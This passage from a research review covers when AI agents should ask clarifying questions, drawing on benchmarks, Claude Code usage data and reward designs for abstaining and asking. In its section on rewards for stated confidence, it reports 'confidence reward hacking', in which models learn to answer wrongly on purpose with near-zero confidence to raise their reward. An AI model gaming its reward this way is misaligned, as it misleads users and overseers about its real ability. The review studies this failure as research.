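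The cost of asking does affect behaviour when someone tells the agent about it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, added different descriptions of the user to the instructions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it attempt 300 runs with incomplete requests. The score is the average share of intermediate goals that the agent reached:

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in score from being able to ask |
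|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first extra questions helped much more than the later ones. Going from the busy executive to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Going from no description to the waiting supervisor added 80 more questions but only 2.3 points. Most users would probably not want to answer those last 80 questions, though the exact figures are uncertain because they come from single sets of runs.

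Pu and colleagues also checked by experiment whether each missing detail mattered. They removed information from tasks in three existing tests and had agents attempt the shortened versions several times without asking questions. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents always failed 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing information in 70. Those 70 can be used to detect needless questions. HiL-Bench can detect them only within tasks that are also missing information the agent needs.

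How often the models asked for help varied widely. On tasks that required many different online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both models' pass rates were 32 percentage points higher when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 needed about twice as many questions in total. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its pass rate rose by 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

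### Facts that would change the plan

Ask2Decide, a test from November 2026, replaces such experiments with an exact calculation. Tang and colleagues wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records, while a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records or misstated in them. Because the tasks are mathematical problems, a program called a solver can find the best plan for any set of facts.

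The solver first gives each plan a loss. A plan that can't be carried out loses 1. Any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. Then

regret of not knowing a fact = the lowest worst-case loss that any single plan can guarantee

The worst case covers two situations, one in which the records are right and one in which the hidden fact holds. Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but the driver may have to be back by 10:00, and the shortest route that gets him back in time is 110 km. An agent that doesn't know whether there is a deadline could lose everything by choosing the 100 km route. If it chooses the 110 km route, the worst outcome is that there was no deadline and the route is 10% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.1. If one plan is best in both situations, the regret is zero and there is no reason to ask. Unlike the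 value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities, because it considers only the worst case.

Regret can depend on what else the agent knows. In one task, two vehicles drive people from door to door. The regret for an early deadline on the first vehicle is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it also knows all the other hidden facts. For a limit of 25 minutes per ride, regret rises from zero to 0.141 when the agent knows the other facts. An agent that judged each question separately would ignore the ride limit, much as it would ignore the traveller's visa and luggage in the earlier example.

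Tang and colleagues paired many of the relevant facts with similar ones that don't change the best plan. For instance, the second vehicle also has an early deadline, but the best plan already gets it back in time. An agent that asks indiscriminately should uncover both kinds equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss of first plan when it had to ask | Relevant facts uncovered | Matched irrelevant facts uncovered |
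|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant ones. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of those tasks and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones.

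The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents because the solver generally computes the regret using the hidden fact, which the agent doesn't have when it chooses its question. The second vehicle's deadline turned out not to affect the plan, but an earlier one might have, so asking about it could have been sensible, like the unlucky questions in the city-guessing game. An agent with a solver could still do better by checking which possible answers would change its plan, and Tang and colleagues suggest building one that ranks its questions this way.

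The operator also refuses to answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?". Without this rule, one question could reveal everything. But a real dispatcher would probably answer such a question, so the test makes asking harder than it often is in practice.

Agents could revise a rejected plan twice. After revision, the average losses of the three models that asked regularly fell to between 0.42 and 0.45, although the losses for their first plans had differed much more. GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it asked almost no questions. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, so its final plan is a poor measure of how well it asks. Tang and colleagues therefore base their main score on the first plan.

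### Simulated users and people

An agent learns less from a rejected plan when a person plays the operator than when a language model does. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. When a plan was wrong, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model given the same notes and a simple instruction to play the operator left out the fact in 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

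This difference affects any test in which an agent can act first and wait for a correction, including the experiments with REVOIR. If the simulated user always explains the mistake, guessing looks like a better strategy than it would be with people.

The effect on the agent's results was less clear. With the simple simulated operator, 48.5% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, considerably more than the 32.9% with human operators. The rates for final plans were about the same, at 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with humans.

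The people in this study weren't professional planners, so they had the hidden facts on screen, along with a check of each plan and optional hints. A real dispatcher might explain mistakes more readily, or might forget to mention something obvious to her, so the 43% may not carry over to real workplaces.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which withholds the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it for the main results above. On 24 tasks, 16 of the agent's first plans were impossible with this operator and 14 with the simple one. When the operator revealed every fact at the start, only one or two were impossible. The main finding, that agents plan badly because they don't obtain the facts, therefore holds with both simulations.

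Other comparisons, including the medical study by Bean and colleagues, suggest the same. Tang and colleagues cite *SimulatorArena* (2025) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) for evidence that simulated users are wordier and more polite than people and reveal more information, earlier in the conversation. They cite *Lost in Simulation* (2026) for evidence that these differences change agents' success rates and the mistakes they make.

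The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench answers every well-aimed question with the exact value required. A real colleague might not know the value, might misremember it, or might take a day to reply.

### How often agents ask in everyday use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a sample of 500,000 sessions between real users and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

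Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops match what most benchmarks test. The largest group consists of choices between options, like the choice between a cheap flight and a fast one. HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide don't test such choices, because every gap in their tasks has a fixed answer that somebody already knows.

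An agent that recognises its own uncertainty would be expected to ask more often on harder tasks, and Anthropic cautiously interprets Claude's behaviour this way. But the company can't tell whether Claude stopped at the right moments or whether its questions were necessary. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also have increased the number of questions. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before most of the models in the HiL-Bench ranking existed.

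When an agent should ask also depends on how its users behave. New Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer letting the agent work and correcting it when necessary. This is often reasonable because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible.

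## Whether rewarding answers alone produces overconfident systems

In VagueBench, models asked questions about few of the vague requests, and in HiL-Bench, agents left many of the gaps unresolved. A common explanation is that developers reward only right answers, which teaches models to guess. The best-known argument for this is about models that guess when they could say "I don't know". The expected rewards are different when a model can ask a question and get a reply.

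### The argument from grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students sitting an exam. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or a blank scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Asking for clarification also scores 0 under such grading.

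The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem: one is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". GRPO gives the other three the same negative advantage, so abstaining becomes less likely along with the mistakes. But if none of the four is right, they all score 0 and training changes nothing, so the plain reward doesn't favour guessing on a problem without an answer. A model that stops abstaining on such problems must have learned to do so from problems it could sometimes solve.

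Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the rule in the question. The rule sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and

score for a wrong answer = −t ÷ (1 − t)

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its formula.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". At exactly 75%, answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected score.

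Now add a third option. Suppose a question to the user costs 0.05 and raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%:

| What the model does | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, gets a reply, then answers | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Asks, but nobody replies | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Rewarding answers alone still favours asking over guessing if someone replies, but it favours guessing if nobody does. The claim that answer-only rewards produce overconfident systems is therefore two claims, one about training where nobody answers the system's questions and one about training where someone does.

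### Training with nobody to reply

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built on, and they often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

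This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, learned by imitating other models' reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. It first imitated example replies, then learned from preferences between pairs of replies, and finally went through RLVR, which rewards right answers. On most kinds of question, abstention improved over the first two stages and fell during RLVR. But when the context lacked a necessary detail, as with the dog's weight, the sharp fall came in the first stage, before RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies included too few such cases.

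In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) compared four small models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but only right answers earned a reward. On maths problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often after training.

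The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Afterwards, three of the models refused 79–85% of the unanswerable test problems. The smallest model refused only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems to learn to refuse. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, though three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

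This repair changes both the data and the reward, so it can't show which had suppressed refusals. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that models learned the limits of their knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were about maths, so the model may instead have learned to refuse questions on any other subject.

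Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, come closest to isolating the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Every copy could say "I don't know", for a reward of 0, and a right answer earned 1. The penalty for a wrong answer differed from copy to copy:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
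|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost never |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | None | Always |

The copy with no penalty also needed slightly different training settings to keep its answers in the right format, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The experiment is good evidence that the reward determines whether a trained model abstains. Unlike the study by Shi and colleagues, it doesn't compare the model before and after training.

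The researchers repeated their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and right answers only from about 88.6% to 87.6%, so most of the answers the model gave up were wrong.

Guessing does the most harm on questions that are hard for the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a model trained with plain RLVR had an overconfidence score of 0 on a test where it got 93% of answers right, and 0.389 on one where it got 5% right.

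### Training with someone to reply

*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) compared two rewards for a model that could question a simulated user about ambiguous requests. One reward depended only on the final outcome, while the other graded the questions. The user's replies improved results more with the outcome reward in nine of ten comparisons, though only one difference was statistically clear. An outcome reward therefore doesn't have to discourage asking, and here it worked at least about as well as rewarding the questions directly.

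But a reward that favours asking isn't enough if the model never tries it, as in the flight example at the start. *AbstentionBench* and the maths studies had no user, and many simulated users volunteer everything the model needs, so asking brings no benefit. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) took an agent trained with a simulated user who always gave complete replies, and added a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as asking about missing information. After 40 more training steps, the agent still hadn't learned to make these moves, because it so rarely earned the bonus.

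Models also have to learn when to stop asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones. When the number of questions matched the number of missing details, both models recovered about 50 percentage points more of the hidden details than before training. When the models could decide when to stop, the one trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer questions answered and the one trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer, and both left information unrecovered. The simulated user's behavior in training can therefore affect later asking as much as the reward does.

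### Raters who see a single reply

Developers reward chatbots for more than right answers. They often have people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a question before seeing whether the question helps.

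Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters undervalue questions when they choose between responses without seeing the answer a question leads to. They propose letting each rater reply to the question and see the resulting answer before choosing. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

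They tested the idea with simulated users on AmbigQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions. Each user had one reading of the question in mind. The scores below combine precision and recall for the answers that users received, out of 100:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
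| The same, plus a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus preferences based on the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring replies by looking one exchange ahead gave the best results for all three models. But the scoring methods differed in more than how far ahead they looked, since the reward model for single replies was trained on general conversations, while the later-answer method checked replies against this task's answer key. No human raters took part, so the comparison doesn't test whether people undervalue questions.

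The scores also rose on questions with only one reading, from 25.4 for Llama 2's direct answers to 38.3 with the best training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help even when the original question is unambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user had access to the expected answer and its replies contained hints. The researchers discarded replies that included the answer, but subtler hints could have remained.

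The method also didn't teach Llama 2 much about when to ask. When the model could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help.

### Faults of three-way rewards

Reinforced Hesitation is one of several methods with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering then has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with four options:

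| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance above which answering is better | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so neither model stood to gain by abstaining in the first row. Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training. If its confidence in nearly every answer was close to that, raising the threshold from 37.5% to 50% would have switched most of its answers to "I don't know", which may explain its jump between the second and third rows. A three-way reward works well only if the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

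Other researchers found a similar jump. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with abstention rewards from −1 to 0, again with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At −1, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, they answered far less, and further increases in the reward made little difference. Those increases should have made the models more selective, because a model maximizing its expected reward would answer at −0.9 whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, but at 0 only above 50%.

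Training can also get stuck on always abstaining. If every attempt in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the model can't learn to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. On the logic puzzles, for example, the copy trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained and so scored 0. Training had missed a better strategy, since the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 under the harsher rule.

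The opposite problem arises when a model rarely abstains at the start. On open-ended maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards, whatever the reward for doing so. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

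*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a refusal more on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong than on those it usually got right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left the answering model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide whether to show each of its answers. On one set of trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a simpler confidence filter showed 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Several variants of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored worse than always abstaining.

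### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also be overconfident in what it says about itself, for example by claiming to be 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time. The plain reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it neither encourages nor corrects such claims. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, which rewards both accuracy and calibration. If the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, then

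reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −c²

A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect a reward of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.2 if it claims certainty. In general, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

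Other formulas with the same purpose can reward deliberate mistakes. One logarithmic formula gives 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. For any given answer, the model again maximizes its expected score by stating its true confidence. But if that confidence is 60%, its expected score is −0.07. It could get almost 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence close to zero. The model therefore scores better on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

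*Beyond Binary Rewards* showed this on a small artificial task. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was zero. With RLCR's formula, it got 34.4% right and stayed well calibrated.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names this behaviour confidence reward hacking and reports that it can also occur on practical datasets, where a model does it on only some questions. This is harder to notice than a total collapse, because the model still answers the rest normally and its calibration looks good. Even RLCR's formula becomes unsafe if a designer doubles the weight on calibration. The expected reward for answering honestly is then 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being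 correct. This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so the model scores better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards give no advantage to false confidence or deliberate mistakes, and their result connects RLCR to the exam rule. Suppose the exam rule's threshold t varies at random between questions, and the model answers only if its stated confidence is above t. Averaging the scores over any mix of thresholds gives such a reward. RLCR's formula is the average when the probability of each threshold is proportional to 1 − t, which makes low thresholds more common than high ones.

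### Why learning to abstain is not learning to ask

A model needs only the chance that its current answer is right to decide whether to abstain, but to decide whether to ask, it must also estimate how much a reply would help. Suppose again that a model is 60% sure and asking a question loses 0.05 points, but the reply would raise its chance of being right only to 70%. Under the plain rule, asking is worth 0.65 and guessing 0.60, so the model should ask. If each error loses 3 points, asking is worth −0.25 and the model should say "I don't know". An error penalty can therefore make a model abstain when it would otherwise have asked.

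The penalty can also make a question more valuable. A model that is 80% sure and could reach 90% by asking gains 0.05 from the question under the plain rule and 0.35 under the penalty. Whether a penalty encourages asking depends on how good the replies are, and a model can't learn this from training in which nobody replies.

The abstention studies didn't reward asking questions. In one problem from the study by Shi and colleagues, someone had erased one number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the problem gave the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the fact that the list started at 1. A helpful reply would ask for the first number, but the grading program accepted only the exact words "I don't know", so the question would have earned 0, the same as an invented answer.

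*Abstain-R1* (2026) bases its reward for unanswerable questions on both declining to answer and correctly identifying what is missing. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way became competitive with much larger systems on such questions. This training is a step towards asking, since a user who reads "I can't solve this without the first number" knows what to supply. But it ends before the user replies, so the model gets no practice in using the reply or judging whether it was worth requesting.

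Asking the user can't resolve every uncertainty. The main example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is the birthday of one of its authors, which most users wouldn't know either, so asking them would be over-asking. Kalai and colleagues say their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from a user who means landlines. Their argument is about facts the model doesn't know, while most clarifying questions are about what the user wants. *AbstentionBench* includes both kinds of uncertainty, but it counts clarifying questions, caveats and "I don't know" all as abstention, so a lower score could reflect a drop in any of the three.

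### Other possible causes

The training experiments support the first claim. When nobody can reply, models rewarded only for answers keep guessing, and small models refuse less often than they did before this training. The second claim has much less support, and other causes could explain why models seldom ask questions.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, explains why models make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining, the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong will be roughly the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. But pretraining doesn't explain overconfidence well, because models at this stage are often well calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining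 and less closely after reinforcement learning.

The example replies that models imitate are a more likely cause. Tülu 3 lost much of its caution about missing context while imitating them. In the work on CIGAsk, a method described in the next section, a model trained only by imitation never asked questions. Llama-3.1-8B, which asked least often on VagueBench, had learned from example replies and preferences between replies rather than from RLVR. A model can therefore fail to ask even if it was never rewarded for right answers alone, although such a reward could still make the habit worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models abstained less well than their ordinary versions. It attributes this to their reasoning training as a whole, which can include both imitation and rewards.

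Models might also fail to notice that anything is missing, though there is evidence against this for reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that they distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they answer both. *AbstentionBench* found doubts in written reasoning, which suggests the same. But working out which fact would make a problem solvable is harder than noticing that it is unsolvable. In QuestBench, models often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve with full information.

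If models do notice, an instruction might be enough to change their behavior, but the evidence conflicts. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that prompts can't override training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much larger response by offering 0.4 points for "I don't know", asking for a confidence score and adding some principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of a set of obscure factual questions to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. The studies used different questions and models, but offering points for abstaining may also work better in a prompt than threatening to take points away. In tests of the separate parts of the *I-CALM* prompt, the announced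 reward for "I don't know" had the largest effect.

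## Rewards that teach models to ask clarifying questions

To learn how useful a question is, a model needs to practice in conversations where someone answers it. Researchers usually use a simulated user for this. The simplest methods use only an outcome reward, while newer ones add a reward for each question.

### Rewarding the result of a conversation

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind, had a model question simulated users, then trained it to imitate the conversations that led to good results. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) has a simulated user continue the conversation after each reply and rewards the reply according to how the conversation turns out. A question that delays the answer can therefore still score well if the later answer is better. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight practice environments,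 such as planning a trip or working out what a user has in mind, and rewards models for their results over whole conversations.

None of this settles how large the penalty for asking a question should be. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty in the model's instructions and varies it during training. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus the stated penalty for the questions, so a single model learns to ask often when the penalty is low and seldom when it is high. A developer can then adjust how often the model asks without retraining it. In the first flight example, a penalty of 0.1 made asking worthwhile whenever a guess would succeed less than 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, the model should ask only when a guess would succeed less than 60% of the time.

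A reward based only on the result can still discourage good questions. Suppose an agent asks for the day and the departure airport, gets both, and then enters the date in the wrong format, so the booking fails. It earns 0, the same as an agent that guessed wrong. If other attempts at the request succeeded, training makes the good questions less likely along with the formatting mistake.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, call such attempts "honorable failures". They also measured how often all the attempts at a request earned the same reward, in which case a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. Early in the training of two small models, this happened for 31–42% of requests in two sets of tasks and for 76–81% in a third set, made up of long customer-service problems.

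A per-question reward can credit a good question even if the model makes a mistake later, but only if the designer can measure what the question contributed. Three methods from 2026 measure this using the user's reply. AR-BED measures what the reply reveals about a hidden fact, InfoPO measures how much the reply changes the model's next action, and CIGAsk measures how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

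### Information about the hidden fact

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used expected information gain to choose training examples rather than directly as a reward. They had Llama 2 propose several questions in games of Twenty Questions, calculated the gain of each, and paired informative questions with uninformative ones. They then trained the model to prefer the more informative question in each pair. Its questions became more informative, even for kinds of objects it had not been trained on. However, the pairs don't include how much more informative one question is than the other.

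AR-BED, the method of Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, uses the gain itself as the reward. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, to identify animals with up to 20 questions. They started from a fixed list of 200 animals. For each animal, GPT-5 estimates how likely the replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be to a proposed question. A program gives more weight to the animals that fit the earlier replies, then calculates

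reward = the average of log(probability of the reply for this animal ÷ overall probability of the reply)

The expected information gain, measured here in nats, is the average gain over every animal and every possible reply, weighted by their probabilities. The model writes out its reasoning before each question, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning and the question together.

The trained model plays without the list or GPT-5. Another method, which calculates information gain during the game, took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for AR-BED. The trained model also found the hidden object more often than the untrained one in all four categories tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The untrained model found it less often in all four when it reasoned before asking. Reasoning had greatly helped the Qwen models in the city-guessing games, so its value seems to depend on the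 model and the task.

#### Expected or realised gain

The reward could instead use the realised gain, but that depends partly on luck, as it did in the city-guessing games.

Kriz and colleagues trained one model with each reward. On animals, the model trained on expected gain averaged 0.330 nats per question and won 43.3% of its games, while the one trained on realised gain averaged 0.290 nats and won 34.0%. Expected gain also worked better on plants and countries, but on celebrities the model trained on it won 17.3% of games, compared with 23.3% for realised gain. The two rewards may differ in more than luck, because the hidden animal always came from 100 of the 200 on the list, while expected gain was calculated over all 200.

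The choice of list matters more. When the researchers trained a model with a list of 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, its success rate on animals fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent question about animals in general, but it earns no reward when the list contains only mammals. The model trained on mammals was also worse at identifying mammals than the one trained on varied animals.

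#### Looking further ahead

The most informative next question can lead to a worse sequence of questions, so the researchers also tried adding the gain from later questions to the reward. They built an artificial diagnosis task in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which of the other tests will be informative. A model rewarded only for immediate gain avoided this test and identified the disease in 30.2% of cases after five tests. A model whose reward also counted the next test's gain learned to start with it and identified the disease in 75.0%.

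Looking ahead made little difference in Twenty Questions. Over three questions, the best look-ahead version gained about 0.012 nats more per question than the model rewarded for immediate gain. This is unsurprising because players can word their questions freely.

#### From guessing games to patients

For the medical experiment, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on a version of Twenty Questions about diseases, then tested it on MediQ, the simulated consultations described earlier. The model asked five questions of a patient played by GPT-5, and another copy of GPT-5 chose an answer based on the conversation. As in the *ALFA* experiment, only the model asking the questions changed.

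On skin conditions that weren't in the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. In specialties not covered in training, such as psychiatry and cardiology, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are about four more correct answers in 95 cases and five more in 92, so they are only weak evidence that the skill transfers to medical dialogue.

#### Repeated questions

AR-BED's reward is hard to exploit with vague questions, because the reply can only be "yes", "no" or "maybe". Repeating a question with a definite answer earns nothing, since the first reply settled it. But repeating a question with an uncertain answer can still earn a reward, because the formula treats each reply as new evidence. If GPT-5 is unsure whether people would call an otter cute, asking "Is it cute?" twice appears to bring new information both times.

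### Change in the model's next action

Most requests to a chatbot have no list of possible meanings. InfoPO avoids the need for one by checking whether the reply affected what the model did next. It compares the probability of the model's next action after the real reply with its probability after a placeholder, the words "No information found.":

reward = the average of log(probability of each word with the reply ÷ probability with the placeholder)

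The average covers the words of the next action. The model has already produced the action, so the calculation needs no further conversation. Training took about 1.6 times as long on average.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds, so InfoPO adds it to the usual outcome reward. A gate gives the information reward the most weight when all the attempts at a request have the same result, and less when the results differ.

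#### What the theorem covers

Kong and colleagues prove that their reward equals, on average, the mutual information between the user's reply and the model's next action. The proof compares the real reply with an average over all possible user replies, but the training program compares it with the placeholder.

Suppose a user is equally likely to name any of five days, and the model always searches for flights on the day the user names. Averaged over the possible replies, the model has a 20% chance of searching for Thursday. When the user names Thursday, the gain is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, which is exactly the information the reply gives about the day. But a model given the reply "No information found." would probably ask again. If it would search for Thursday only 2% of the time, the gain over that baseline is 3.91 nats. The extra 2.30 nats reward the model for getting any reply at all.

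The program also divides the gain by the number of words in the action, a step that isn't in the proof. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but doesn't describe the reward that the model learns from. Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders and found similar average rewards, from 0.193 to 0.220. This shows that the placeholder's wording matters little, but all four stand for a missing reply, so the test doesn't address the difference from the theorem.

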